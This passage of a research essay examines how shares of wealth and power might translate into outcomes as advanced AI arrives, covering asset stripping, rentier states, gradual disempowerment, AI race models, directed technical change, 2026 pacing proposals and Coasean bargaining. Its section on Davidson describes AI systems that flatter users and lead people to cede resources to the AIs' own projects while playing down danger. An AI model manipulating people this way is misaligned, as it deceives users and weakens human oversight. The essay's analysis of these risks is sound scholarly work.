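The solution in which nobody strips is unstable. If 1% of owners strip, the value of building falls to about 0.985, so 1.5% of owners now prefer to strip. That lowers the value of building again, and this continues until two thirds of owners are stripping. The chance of the rule of law is then 1/9, and the average owner gets about 0.56. Under the rule of law, every owner would have got 1 by building, which is at least as much as any owner can get by stripping.

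Small changes in who holds the assets can have large effects. If a random tenth of owners always build and support the law, the fraction of all owners who support it rises from 33% to 48%, and the law's chance of success more than doubles, to 23%. If a third always support it, everyone else eventually does too. Hoff and Stiglitz suggest that selling companies to corrupt managers and criminals may have done disproportionate damage by removing owners who would always build and support the law.

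Whether secure holdings would solve this problem depends on where the security comes from. In the model, if builders could keep enough of their returns without the rule of law to make building worth at least 1/2 instead of 1/4, everyone would build and support the law. But many Russian owners found security by sending money abroad, so they could profit from weak courts at home while stronger courts elsewhere protected the proceeds. Humanity as a whole has no foreign courts, but a single group might find a similar refuge behind its own guards or in another jurisdiction.

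The evidence for the model is suggestive. Hoff and Stiglitz expected asset stripping to be easier in countries rich in oil and minerals, and they had data on 14 post-communist countries. Where oil and minerals made up less than a tenth of exports, about 40% of firms distrusted the legal system, compared with 68% where they made up more than a fifth. However, distrust was highest in Moldova, which had the lowest resource exports. Hoff and Stiglitz warn that the sample is too small for reliable conclusions, and that weak law could hold back manufacturing and so make a country depend more on resources.

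### States that needed their people

Governments may also maintain good institutions because they need something from the people who use them. Kulveit and colleagues argue that economies and states have served people reasonably well partly for this reason. Companies need people as workers and customers, since labour receives about 60% of US GDP and consumer spending makes up about 70%. Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, and enough voluntary compliance that they don't have to enforce every rule. States funded schools and extended political rights partly because they needed skilled workers and motivated armies.

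Even a dictator needs people to staff the police and the army. Soldiers may refuse to fire on a crowd, and a government that harms the population they come from risks losing their support. If AI systems could do the work of employees, officials and soldiers, governments would need much less from the population. Citizens could still vote, but a government would lose less by ignoring them. In the game of Clark and colleagues, L, the value the government gets from a citizen's loyalty, would fall for most citizens, and their complaints would stop working even if their alternatives were as good as before.

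A government could come to depend much less on most of its citizens for tax revenue without any change in who owns the world's assets. Suppose wages make up 60% of a country's income and everyone earns the same wage. The other 40% is income from capital, and the richest tenth own 80% of the capital. Under a flat tax on all income, the other nine tenths pay 62% of the revenue. If AI then replaces all human workers and all income goes to the owners of capital, the same nine tenths pay only 20%. Their share of assets hasn't changed, but their ability to work, which was never part of that share, has lost its value.

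Redistribution could restore citizens' incomes without restoring their influence. According to Kulveit and colleagues, a state that taxes AI profits and pays them out to citizens no longer needs citizens to be productive or cooperative, but citizens need the state for their living, which gives it economic leverage over them. Kulveit and colleagues describe this as shifting the burden, because using the state to correct the economy makes people more dependent on the state's goodwill just as its reasons for it weaken.

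### The evidence from oil-funded states

States that depend on oil revenue are the closest existing comparison. Political scientists call them *rentier states* because they rely more on income from a resource than on taxes from their citizens. Clark and colleagues divide explanations of why such states tend to be authoritarian into two kinds. In the first, oil money can pay for patronage and repression, which help a ruler resist demands for reform. In the second, oil money lets a ruler keep taxes low and spending high, so citizens demand less and have less to bargain with. The second kind implies that the effect depends on oil's share of government revenue rather than on how much oil a country has.

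Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo challenged the whole pattern in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011). Earlier studies mostly compared countries with each other over short periods, but oil-rich countries may differ from others in ways unrelated to oil. Haber and Menaldo used long historical records to follow each country over time. They found that countries did not become more authoritarian as they relied more on oil and minerals, and several of their tests suggested a shift towards democracy.

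Jørgen Andersen and Michael Ross replied in *The Big Oil Change* (2014) with evidence that oil made dictatorships less likely to become democratic only after governments took control of the industry in the 1970s. Until then, foreign companies had kept much of the profit. If they are right, a state needs to capture the profits before oil can free it from depending on its citizens. For AI, this suggests that high profits alone would not create a rentier state, but taxing them successfully might.

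Clark and colleagues argue that oil can prevent democracy from emerging but need not weaken one that is already well established. Canada, Norway, the United Kingdom and the United States all had strong democratic institutions before they received large oil revenues. That is encouraging for countries that are already democratic when AI profits arrive. However, oil wealth is a smaller change than the one Kulveit and colleagues fear. Norway still needs human teachers, engineers and soldiers, and Norwegians still pay tax on their wages. No country has yet had to keep its institutions working when it no longer needed its people's labour.

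Foreign aid frees a government from depending on its own citizens but makes it dependent on donors. According to Clark and colleagues, donors can promote limited political reforms if they want them and can credibly threaten to cut off aid. Studies have linked aid to democratic reforms after the Cold War but not during it, when donors were more concerned with keeping allies. Similarly, a state that lived on taxes from AI companies might come to rely on their owners, and whether this helped anyone else would depend partly on what those owners wanted.

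### Capital ownership and concentrated power

Tom Davidson, who researches the risks of advanced AI, doubts that this process would disempower humanity as a whole. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, he argues that losing wages does not by itself transfer wealth from people to machines. People already own the capital, and AI can invest it for them. If AI systems earn no wages, all income goes to human owners.

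If AI systems do earn wages, competition could still keep those wages low. Companies can quickly build more computing power and run more AI workers on it, which would push wages down towards the cost of running the workers. If AI systems still earned a lot, governments could tax their income at more than 50% and give the money to people. In the earlier example of relative disempowerment, AI systems receive 1,800 of the 2,000 units that an economy produces. A 50% tax on that income would raise the human share from 10% to 55%, but 900 of people's 1,100 units would then come through the state. Kulveit and colleagues worry about this kind of dependence.

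Davidson applies similar reasoning to culture and politics. AI may produce most books, films and conversation, but people with money would still decide what to buy. People manipulated by AI would visibly do badly, and others would learn not to follow their example. He accepts that states will have less reason to serve citizens whose labour they don't need. But he finds it hard to see how the people who run the leading states and AI companies would lose their own power unless the AI systems were misaligned, partly because he thinks such a small group could coordinate to prevent it.

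Davidson therefore expects power to concentrate among owners, executives and officials. Elites would not need a coup, since they could let markets and competition disempower everyone else. He guesses that a future in which the technical problem of alignment is solved but all humans are still disempowered is about ten times less likely than either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misalignment. He also warns against treating every transfer of decisions to AI as a loss, because people can be selfish and incompetent, and well-aligned AI might give them more effective control over what happens.

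His argument about ownership is strong, and assuming stable shares makes it stronger by ruling out a large transfer of wealth to AI. But several of his steps depend on working institutions. An ordinary shareholder's claim on an AI-run company is worth something only if the company's controllers respect it or a court enforces it. Aligned AI does not guarantee this, because it may faithfully serve a manager who wants to cheat the shareholders, as many Russian managers did. A tax of more than 50% needs officials who can find the income and a government willing to collect the tax from powerful owners, and paying the proceeds to everyone needs a government that still cares what everyone wants.

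Other steps in Davidson's argument depend much less on shared institutions. Competition can push AI wages down wherever companies are free to build more computing power. Some humans can stay powerful even without courts, provided the AI systems that guard their property obey them. Davidson therefore has a good case that somebody will remain in charge, but a weaker one that the rest of the population will keep its income and rights. People who own almost nothing would gain little if their share stayed stable.

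Davidson also argues that a gradual process leaves time to respond. Its effects would become clearer as it unfolded, and people could use powerful AI to help address them. This requires honest information and some way to act on it. His attempt at the strongest argument for gradual disempowerment shows how both could fail. He imagines about 20 leading AI companies in several rival blocs, selling systems that flatter their users. People adopt ideologies that justify leaving ever more resources to the AI systems' own worthless projects, and they prefer systems that play down the danger. The sensible minority who want the truth gradually lose their share of wealth. If shares of wealth stayed stable, that last step would not happen, but people could still stop heeding warnings while keeping everything they owned.

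### Opposition to gradual decline

These accounts may underestimate how actively people would resist. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticises gradual scenarios, including that of Kulveit and colleagues, for describing a society that slides towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. In his view, they include feedback that worsens the decline but omit feedback that could slow or reverse it. Workers may organise, voters may demand restrictions, and countries may adopt AI at very different speeds. He doubts that technology alone determines the result, since people decide whether to build an invention and whether to use it.

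This is only partly fair to Kulveit and colleagues. They consider whether states could regulate markets or citizens could restrain states, and argue that such checks may fail or create new dependence. But they say much less about how people might organise, and Jedlička has good historical reason to expect conflict. Conflict may not protect institutions, though, and could damage them or bring a more repressive government to power.

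Jedlička emphasizes people's expectations. Depositors who expect a bank to fail withdraw their money and can ruin a sound bank. He thinks the expectation of advanced AI could similarly cause a sudden upheaval, which he calls a *social singularity*, before the technology arrives. Expectations matter as much in Hoff and Stiglitz's model, where owners who doubt that the rule of law will come are more likely to strip assets, which makes it less likely to come. A credible movement to defend institutions could have the opposite effect by convincing owners that the law will last.

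Jedlička expects people to mobilise before or during AI deployment. If Kulveit and colleagues are right about where people's leverage comes from, a strike at that stage would be far more effective than one after AI has replaced the strikers.

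## The pace and direction of technological change

The faster AI develops, the less time people have to organise before it replaces them. If the premise of fixed possibilities is right, such timing hardly affects the long-run future.

### The cost of a delay

Christiano's reason for the premise is that present decisions may shift the settlement of space by decades, but the astronomical events that would put distant resources out of reach take far longer. The philosopher Toby Ord writes in *The Precipice* (2020) that the expansion of the universe carries about one five-billionth of the reachable galaxies beyond reach each year. A 50-year delay would therefore put about a hundred-millionth of them out of reach.

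Ord's figure seems right as an estimate of what is lost by reaching other galaxies later. But if the loss is so small, delay is worthwhile whenever it makes extinction even slightly less likely. By Ord's figure, a 50-year delay would be worthwhile if it cut the risk by more than one in a hundred million. Nick Bostrom made a similar calculation in *Astronomical Waste* (2003) and concluded that reducing the risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of over ten million years. Present decisions could greatly change the chance that anyone survives, even though they may hardly change how many galaxies the survivors can reach.

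Some choices may also be impossible to undo. Assadi, in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, points out that AI systems need not age or die, and that people could copy them and reset them if their goals drifted. If such systems make the important decisions and enforce the laws, the goals people first give them could last indefinitely, even if they chose them in a hurry.

The order in which technologies arrive matters as well as their pace. Suppose a dangerous technology is ten years away and the safeguard against it is fifteen, leaving people exposed for five years. Doubling the speed of all research would shorten the exposure to two and a half years, while halving the speed would lengthen it to ten. Speeding up only the safeguard, so that it arrives in year nine, would remove the exposure. Slowing all research equally is therefore not always safer, but it helps when protection depends on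 calendar time, for instance because people need years to study each new system or pass laws.

In the comments on Christiano's post, Wei Dai gave timing as an example of how groups could copy their rivals successfully and still miss most of what they want. If timing matters, getting the right resources too late is not equivalent to getting them on time.

### Slowing down alone

Suppose ten equal groups are each ten years away from building a powerful new kind of AI. If nine of them halve their speed, the tenth will still finish in ten years. As with best-shot goods, the greatest effort determines the outcome for everyone, but here most groups may want slower progress.

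Strategy-stealing makes restraint even harder. If one of ten groups gets richer by developing AI quickly, the other nine have to copy its strategy or lose part of their share of resources, so all ten end up developing AI as fast as the most impatient group.

A lab that slows down by itself may still reduce the danger, even if it hardly changes when stronger models arrive. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) models three labs that each divide their computing power between customers, safety work and research on stronger models. A catastrophe at any lab destroys what all three hoped to gain. A lab that finishes earlier has a better chance of winning a commercial prize, but a slower lab has learned more about safety by the time it reaches each level of capability.

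Gan calculates how much a further month of delay must reduce the accumulated hazard before a lab will accept it. (A hazard of 0.01 is roughly a 1% chance of catastrophe.)

1. Under a common rule, all the labs wait together and none loses its place. A month then costs them only the discount on future income, which Gan sets at 0.0025.
2. A lab that decides alone counts only a third of the hazard that its own speed adds, since the other two labs bear the rest. It therefore needs three times the reduction, or 0.0075.
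3. It also fears losing the prize. With N labs, this adds κ(N − 1)π, where κ is how strongly a month's lead improves the odds of winning and π is the prize's share of everything at stake. With κ at 0.075 and π at one half, the addition is 0.075.
4. The lab therefore accepts the month only if it removes at least 0.0825 of hazard, 33 times what would be enough under the common rule.

The model gives the following results.

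| | Computing power spent on capability research | Months until the first lab finishes | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three race | 50% | 18 | 75% |
| One lab slows and the others respond | 0.06% by one, 35% by the others | About 20 | 57% |
| A common rule slows all three | 0.06% | 69 | 6% |

If only one lab holds back, risk falls by 27% as much as it would under the common rule, although the first arrival is delayed by only about two months.

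That 27% depends on Gan's assumption that each lab contributes equally to the industry's hazard. On this assumption, if nine out of ten labs slowed to the common-rule level and the tenth kept racing, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to about 18%. But if one racing lab is as dangerous as ten, perhaps because the danger comes from whichever system first passes some threshold, slowing the other nine would barely reduce that chance.

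Gan's figures illustrate a scenario and are not forecasts. The 75% risk is an input taken from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. If the racing labs face a 25% risk instead, the common rule lowers it to about 4%, so there is less to gain from the rule, though racing is still much more dangerous.

### Racing to the precipice

In Gan's game, labs choose their speed while their safety effort stays fixed. In *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), teams instead choose their safety effort and can get ahead by skimping on it.

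Each of n teams has an ability c, drawn uniformly at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s builds the first AI, which succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e. Here e measures enmity, from 0, where a team does not care which team succeeds, to 1, where it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

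If nobody knows anyone's ability, including their own, the teams settle on a level of safety as follows.

1. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount d raises its chance of winning by d/μ.
2. Winning instead of a rival is worth s × e to the team, because the AI succeeds with probability s and the team prefers its own success by e.
3. The team already had a 1/n chance of winning. In that case, the lower safety costs it d, for an expected loss of d/n.
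4. The gain and the loss balance when s = μ/(en). If this is 1 or more, every team chooses complete safety.

The chance of disaster is then 1 − μ/(en). The table applies this formula, and those that Armstrong and colleagues derive for better-informed teams, with μ set to 2. At that value, the greatest possible difference in ability counts twice as much as abandoning every precaution.

| Teams | Enmity | Risk if nobody knows any abilities | Risk if each team knows its own | Risk if everyone knows all of them |
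|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 10 | 1 | 80% | 82% | 82% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 10 | 0.5 | 60% | 67% | 65% |

The teams in each row start with equal prospects, but this does not protect them. If no team knows any team's ability, ten moderately hostile teams run the same risk as five fully hostile ones. More teams usually mean more danger, except when each team knows only its own ability and ability matters a great deal. With μ at 10 and full enmity, the risk is 1.3% for two teams but 0.5% for five, because only weak teams take risks and the winner is less likely to be weak when there are five teams.

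Surprisingly, information about the teams' abilities increases the risk. A team that knows it is weak will cut its precautions to stay in the race. If all abilities are public, the leading team always wins, but it can take precautions only in proportion to its lead. With full enmity and a lead of 0.2 over the runner-up, it chooses a safety level of 0.2 and causes a disaster four times out of five. Teams without any such information cannot react to a close rival in this way.

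Later work qualifies this result. In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager find that information about rivals' capabilities can lead states to compete less if they learn that they are far apart, or harder if they learn that they are close. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), people chose between safe and unsafe development over at least five rounds, without knowing when the race would end. The experiment tested whether they responded mostly to the level of risk, their own taste for risk or their position in the race. As the title indicates, falling behind pushed them towards unsafe development.

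Publishing capability findings lets rivals use them as well as see how far ahead a lab is. Gan calculates that if every lab published its findings immediately, they would all slow to the pace of the common rule, because none could get ahead and each would bear all the hazard its research added. Gan treats this as an ideal case because real publication comes with delays, leaves some findings secret and also reaches foreign competitors.

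In Armstrong and colleagues' deliberately simple model, teams choose once, cannot inspect each other and cannot punish a team that cuts corners. Agreements can change all three conditions, which is why Armstrong and colleagues recommend building trust, sharing discoveries and merging projects.

### Markets and the direction of research

A group that cannot slow technology down might still influence what kind of technology people develop. The economist Daron Acemoglu explains how in *Directed Technical Change* (2002). Firms choose which inventions to pursue based on the profit they expect. An invention that serves a larger market sells more copies (the market size effect), and one that helps make scarcer, more expensive goods earns more per copy (the price effect).

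If the number of skilled workers rises relative to unskilled ones, two opposing effects change the profit from inventing tools for skilled workers. The tools have more potential users, but what those workers produce becomes cheaper. Which effect is larger depends on σ, which measures how easily employers can replace one kind of worker with the other. If the ratio of skilled to unskilled workers is multiplied by x, the relative profit from inventing for skilled workers is at first multiplied by x^((σ − 1)/σ). When the ratio quadruples, the relative profit doubles if σ is 2 but falls to a quarter of its previous level if σ is 0.5. Acemoglu uses the model to explain why the growing supply of American college graduates did not hold their wages down for long. In his account, firms developed more technology for graduates to use, which raised demand for them.

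In *Market Size in Innovation* (2004), Acemoglu and Joshua Linn used changes in the ages of the US population to predict demand for different types of drug. When the potential market for a type grew by 1%, the number of new drugs of that type rose by 4% to 6%.

A group with a tenth of the world's wealth can therefore use its spending to attract some research towards what it wants, but its influence need not be proportional to its share, because most research has a fixed cost. Suppose ten equal groups each have 10 to spend, sellers keep half of their revenue as profit before development costs, and a new product costs 20 to develop. If nine groups want one product and the tenth wants another, the first product is developed because it would earn a profit of 45, but the second is not because it would earn only 5. People with rare diseases have this problem, and in 1983 the United States began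 offering tax credits and exclusive sales rights to companies that develop drugs for them.

Markets fail more seriously where a technology has effects that nobody pays for. Suppose each of the ten groups can buy a fast AI system that is worth 12 to its owner but does 1 unit of harm to every group, including the owner. A careful system is worth 9 and harms nobody. If all ten groups buy the fast system, each gets 12 and suffers 10 units of harm, which leaves 2, compared with 9 if they all buy the careful one. But a group that switches alone gives up 3 to spare itself only 1 unit of harm, so none switches. A developer looking at sales would conclude that all ten groups want the fast system and spend its research budget on making it faster.

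Research can then make the problem worse. *The Environment and Directed Technical Change* (2012), by Acemoglu and three colleagues, models an economy that can use clean or dirty technology. If dirty technology starts ahead, it has the larger market, so researchers keep improving it and it stays ahead. A carbon tax and subsidies for clean research can reverse this. If clean technology is a good enough substitute, the government needs these policies only until clean technology has caught up. The longer a government waits, the further behind clean technology falls and the more it costs to switch. If AI research works similarly, a temporary collective decision could have lasting effects on which systems people use, but no group could make that decision through its own purchases.

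### Futures that nobody chooses

Market competition is one kind of rivalry that limits which technologies people can choose. The political scientist Allan Dafoe gives a more general account in *On Technological Determinism* (2015). Historians of technology often show that inventors, users and governments could have designed a given machine differently. Dafoe accepts this for small-scale studies, but argues that on larger scales military and economic competition can force societies onto particular paths. People can make real choices at every step, but a country that rejects a technology may fall behind a rival that adopts it, and then have to copy the rival or submit to it.

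Competition could take the world in a direction that almost nobody would have chosen, which Assadi calls an *evolutionary future*. The term excludes a compromise that the leading parties could have accepted at the start, even if it leaves everyone partly dissatisfied.

The rise of agriculture is Assadi's main example. Farming produced more food from the same land, so farming societies grew larger and tended to win fights with hunter-gatherers over territory. Hunter-gatherers gradually moved away, died or took up farming. Early farmers were more malnourished and had more disease than hunter-gatherers, so most people would probably not have chosen the change. The hunter-gatherers who became farmers kept their place by copying what had made their rivals strong, so strategy-stealing worked for them in a sense, but they lost the way of life they might have wanted to protect.

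Assadi identifies three conditions that could prevent such a future. A world government could ban practices that give an advantage but nobody wants to see spread. Without one, strong coordination among many parties might achieve the same. The fishers of Alanya in Turkey, for instance, limited licences, drew lots for numbered fishing spots and moved along one spot each day, and they enforced the system themselves. Finally, if defence were much easier than attack, communities could ignore their competitors. Some hunter-gatherers on remote islands kept their way of life until farmers had ships that could reach them.

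If an evolutionary future is inevitable when all three of these conditions are absent, it is at least as likely as their joint absence. Someone might think there is a 70% chance of no world government, a 60% chance of no strong coordination in that case, and a 50% chance of no strong defensive advantage if both are missing. That person should give an evolutionary future at least a 21% chance, leaving aside extinction and AI takeover. Assadi argues only that dismissing the possibility requires great confidence in one or more of the conditions, and does not defend any particular estimate.

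Whether stable shares meet Assadi's third condition depends on what keeps them stable. They may seem to meet it because no group can take another's holdings, but under strategy-stealing a group keeps its share by matching its rivals, so it can't ignore them. Even a group that nobody could conquer would still face risks from the most advanced technology other groups develop. It could refuse to use a dangerous AI system, but it would still suffer if somebody else's system caused a worldwide catastrophe.

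Some modern evidence counts against Dafoe and Assadi's views. Many countries restrict nuclear power more heavily than fossil fuels, although nuclear power is generally safer and more of it might strengthen their economies. Constitutions and religions also preserve old choices for centuries. Assadi replies that this freedom to keep disadvantageous practices may be temporary. Rich societies can sustain such practices, and technology now changes so quickly that competition has little time to eliminate those poorly suited to each stage. If growth and invention eventually slow, competition could become more effective. Slower change would therefore give people more time to decide, but it would also give competition more time to work unless they had agreed on a way to restrain it.

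Assadi is also wary of the remedies. A world government could become a tyranny with no outside rivals to expose its failures, and efforts to prevent an evolutionary future may not work. Multilateral coordination may be more promising.

### Pacing AI in late 2026

AI development is now testing whether a technology slows down when many people want it to. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, an AP-NORC poll from October 2026, found that 64% of US adults held that view, including majorities of both parties, while 8% thought AI was developing too slowly. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) reports that 63% thought so in February, while 19% thought the pace was about right and 2% thought it was too slow. In a YouGov (2026) poll that ended on 1 June, majorities of Democrats, Independents and Republicans also answered "too quickly".

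The main federal agreement of the autumn does not limit the pace of AI development. On 29 September, the chip maker Nvidia and five AI developers (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits them to internal controls, audits and oversight by their boards. It is voluntary and has no penalties. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". In Gan's model, an accord of this kind can lower the danger of each month of research, but the labs keep racing because their incentive to go faster is unchanged. If the labs increased their safety effort fivefold, to a quarter of their computing power, the chance of catastrophe in the model would still be 54% if they raced, compared with 4% if they made the same effort under a common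 rule.

Voters have had more success deciding where companies may build. On 3 November, they sided against data centres in nearly every local ballot measure on the subject, according to Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). CNBC counted 41 measures in ten states. Capital B's *Revolting Against Data Centers* (2026) reports that the industry won only in Harwood, North Dakota, and that opponents worried about utility bills, water and air pollution.

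These votes gave residents control over their own surroundings, which is often what they wanted, but gave nobody control over the pace of AI. A company that loses one site can look for another, in a state that wants the tax revenue or in another country. If enough places refused, construction would become slower and more expensive, but the voters in each town decide only about their own land. Federal policy also favored construction, and TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* (2026) described the president's support for it five weeks before the votes.

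The most direct proposals for controlling the pace have come from AI companies. On 30 November, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that labs agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, as The Next Web reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026). The limits would rise over time, but labs would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each one. Altman and Brockman said they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control.

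Such limits need a measure of ability. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has suggested *perplexity*, which falls as a model gets better at predicting text. A model with a perplexity of 10 is on average as uncertain about the next piece of text as if it were choosing among ten equally likely options. Researchers often use the logarithm of this number, called *loss*.

On 4 December, Anthropic's chief science officer responded with the company's own figures and offered to work on shared measures. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) agrees that loss is an excellent research tool but sees three drawbacks in using it to set limits. Loss is measured before reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which models learn skills such as coding and solving science problems, so it misses much of what makes them capable. Labs could easily game it.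 A limit on loss would also push labs towards more reinforcement learning, much as limits on battleships pushed navies towards cruisers. Another Anthropic publication, *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, proposes tracking how much AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee AI agents, and how labs divide their computing power.

In Pachocki's plan, as Kaplan describes it, labs individually adopt common limits and commit not to cross them until they can understand and monitor AI well enough. In Gan's model, labs break a voluntary pledge to limit their speed, because each gains by speeding up again once the others have slowed. Even with a good measure, someone would have to detect a breach early enough for the others to respond.

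Detection requires labs to reveal information that could help their competitors. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR, an independent evaluator, had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold confidential information that could speed up other developers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes Pachocki's admission that publishing OpenAI's figures gives competitors "a clearer picture of where we stand". In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, such knowledge can make a close race more dangerous. Pachocki thinks the urgent need for shared safety measures outweighs this concern. He may well be right if the figures help to establish enforceable limits, but if they don't, the labs will mostly have learned how close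 their rivals are.

An agreement among American companies would also leave Chinese labs free to continue. The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026) reported in October that the president had turned down cooperation with China, despite progress at a summit with Xi Jinping. Assadi's condition of strong multilateral coordination was therefore still far from being met at the end of the year, even though leading figures at two of the main competitors had publicly said they wanted limits.

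### Whether people would choose speed

The polls may be a poor guide to what people will want later. Supporters of rapid development can argue that most people have seen only chatbots, and that they will want more speed once AI produces better medicines and cheaper goods. The argument is strongest for people who are old or ill. A twenty-year delay is negligible for distant galaxies, but many patients will not live that long. Christiano's comparison leaves this out because it covers only people's preferences about the long term.

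Experience with AI has not had this effect so far. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) found that chatbot use had risen substantially since summer 2024 and roughly one in four adults used chatbots daily, yet majorities thought AI was advancing too quickly. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) likewise found that Americans were using AI more while their views of it had worsened. Greater use is compatible with these views because people's purchases do not show what pace they would choose for everyone. In the example of the fast and careful AI systems, every group buys the fast one but would still prefer that nobody did.

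Polls have a weakness too, because respondents can say that AI is developing too fast without deciding how many years they would wait for a cancer treatment in exchange for a given reduction in risk. Many might accept a short delay but reject the 51 extra months that Gan's common rule would impose. A large medical breakthrough could also change opinions quickly.

However, approval after the fact is weaker evidence than it seems. Most people alive today would not return to hunting and gathering, but they benefit from thousands of years of improvements that the first farmers, who suffered much of the harm, did not have. Competition can also change what people value, so those who eventually approve of the outcome may do so because competition shaped their values.

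A single well-funded lab can move the frontier forward, so if most people came to want faster progress, they could get it almost at once and without any agreement. Slowing progress requires every leading lab to hold back, and a single refusal can defeat the effort. The majority that already wants a slower pace therefore currently has no reliable way to get it.

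## Bargaining and moral trade as routes from shares to outcomes

If a slower pace is worth more to that majority than speed is worth to the labs, the majority could in principle pay the labs to slow down, and both sides would gain. The premise of efficient bargaining is that groups find and make all such deals. If it holds, wasteful races and the neglect of public goods should not last long, because ending them would create gains for the groups to share.

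### The Coase theorem

The economist Ronald Coase published the classic argument for this premise in 1960. *Voluntariness and the Coase Theorem* (Ellingsen and Paltseva, 2011) gives a modern version, in which voluntary bargaining leads to an efficient outcome if property rights are well defined and perfectly enforced, the parties have complete information, and negotiation costs nothing.

Consider again the ten groups that can each buy either a fast AI system, which is worth 12 to its owner and does 1 unit of harm to every group, or a harmless one worth 9. Suppose nine have chosen the harmless system. If the tenth chose the fast one, it would gain 2 (3 more in value minus 1 in harm), and the other nine would lose 9 in total. If the tenth group has the right to use either system, the others can pay it between 2 and 9 to choose the harmless one. If the others have the right to forbid the fast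 system, the tenth will offer at most 2 for permission, and they will refuse because they would lose 9. The tenth group ends up with the harmless system either way, and the legal right only determines whether the others pay it.

Coase's own examples all involved two parties, one of which harmed the other, so free-riding never arose. The economist George Stigler later called the argument a theorem, but nobody has proved it in full generality. Medema (2020) observes that some economists accept versions of it that others consider demonstrably false.

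### How a share enters the bargain

The Coase theorem predicts an efficient deal but not which one. The mathematician John Nash proposed an answer for two parties in 1950. He assumed that the deal is efficient, that parties in identical positions get the same, that the units used to measure each party's utility make no difference, and that removing options the parties would not have chosen changes nothing. The only rule that meets all four conditions is to choose the deal that maximises (u<sub>A</sub> − d<sub>A</sub>) × (u<sub>B</sub> − d<sub>B</sub>), the product of the parties' gains, where u<sub>A</sub> and u<sub>B</sub> are the utilities A and B get from the deal and d<sub>A</sub> and d<sub>B</sub> are what they get if talks fail.

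When two parties can freely transfer value to each other, each gets its fallback plus half of the total gain. Suppose A owns 60 units and B owns 40, and they could produce another 20 by working together. A ends up with 70 and B with 50. A's larger share gave it a larger fallback, and the final division, 58% to 42%, is close to the original.

A group's fallback matches its share only if others would leave it alone if talks failed. In the earlier contest for a prize of 100, spending bothered one rival only a quarter as much as it bothered the other. If they fight, the eager rival nets 64 by its own count and the ordinary one nets 4. Avoiding the fight would save 32, which Nash's rule divides equally, so the eager rival gets 80 and the ordinary one gets 20. They would reach this bargain even if they had started with equal wealth, because the eager rival would do better in a fight.

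The timing of a bargain can matter too. In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), Fin Moorhouse and the philosopher William MacAskill consider people who mainly want a comfortable life, but who would also like ever more resources once they had one. (Forethought is a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI.) A bargain made today could give such people most of what they want using few resources. If they were already very rich, only their desire for more resources would be left to bargain over, and that would take a lot to satisfy.

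### Moral trade

Bargains can also cover what people think is right. *Moral Trade* (Ord, 2015) defines moral trade as trade made possible by differences in moral views. In one example, Rebecca plans to give $1,000 to a charity that campaigns for gun rights, and Christopher plans to give $1,000 to one that campaigns for gun control. The gifts would largely cancel out. Both also approve of Oxfam, so they agree to give it the whole $2,000 instead.

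The deal can still make sense if the two donors disagree somewhat about the facts. Suppose each thinks their own side's campaigners are twice as effective as the other side's. Each would then value the two opposing gifts together the same as a single $500 gift to their own campaign. They should still trade if each thinks a dollar for Oxfam does more than a quarter as much good as a dollar for their own campaign.

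Ord's default is what would happen without a trade, and it plays the same role as Nash's fallback. Each party refuses any deal that its own moral view ranks below the default. If two people could achieve more by working on one project together, but each slightly prefers to work alone on their own project, they might toss a coin to choose the joint project. Or they could choose one person's project, and that person could donate to the other's favourite charity.

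People have made a few attempts to organise such trades. In the US presidential elections of 2000 and 2004, websites let voters in different states swap votes. In 2000, an Al Gore supporter in a safe state could swap with a Ralph Nader supporter in a swing state, where a vote for Gore was more likely to matter. A federal appeals court later upheld the practice. In 2012, a site called Repledge offered to match Republican and Democratic donations and send the matched money to charity. It closed before making any trades, apparently because of unresolved questions about election law.

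Moral trade works best when groups want different things. Moorhouse and MacAskill imagine a majority that wants a conventional utopia and a minority of utilitarians who want as much happiness as possible. If the majority takes the Milky Way and the minority takes every other galaxy within reach, both get almost everything they want, even though the minority may have started with a small share.

The gains are much smaller if both groups value resources linearly, so that twice as much is always twice as good. Suppose two such groups own a galaxy each and find a way to use both galaxies that is almost perfect by both their standards. Each then gets about two galaxies' worth of value instead of one. Two equal owners can't gain more than this from such a compromise, and they usually gain less because no use of the galaxies suits both so well. For instance, people who worship different gods may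 be unable to combine their worship, though both could trade with an environmentalist.

### A common good that everyone values a little

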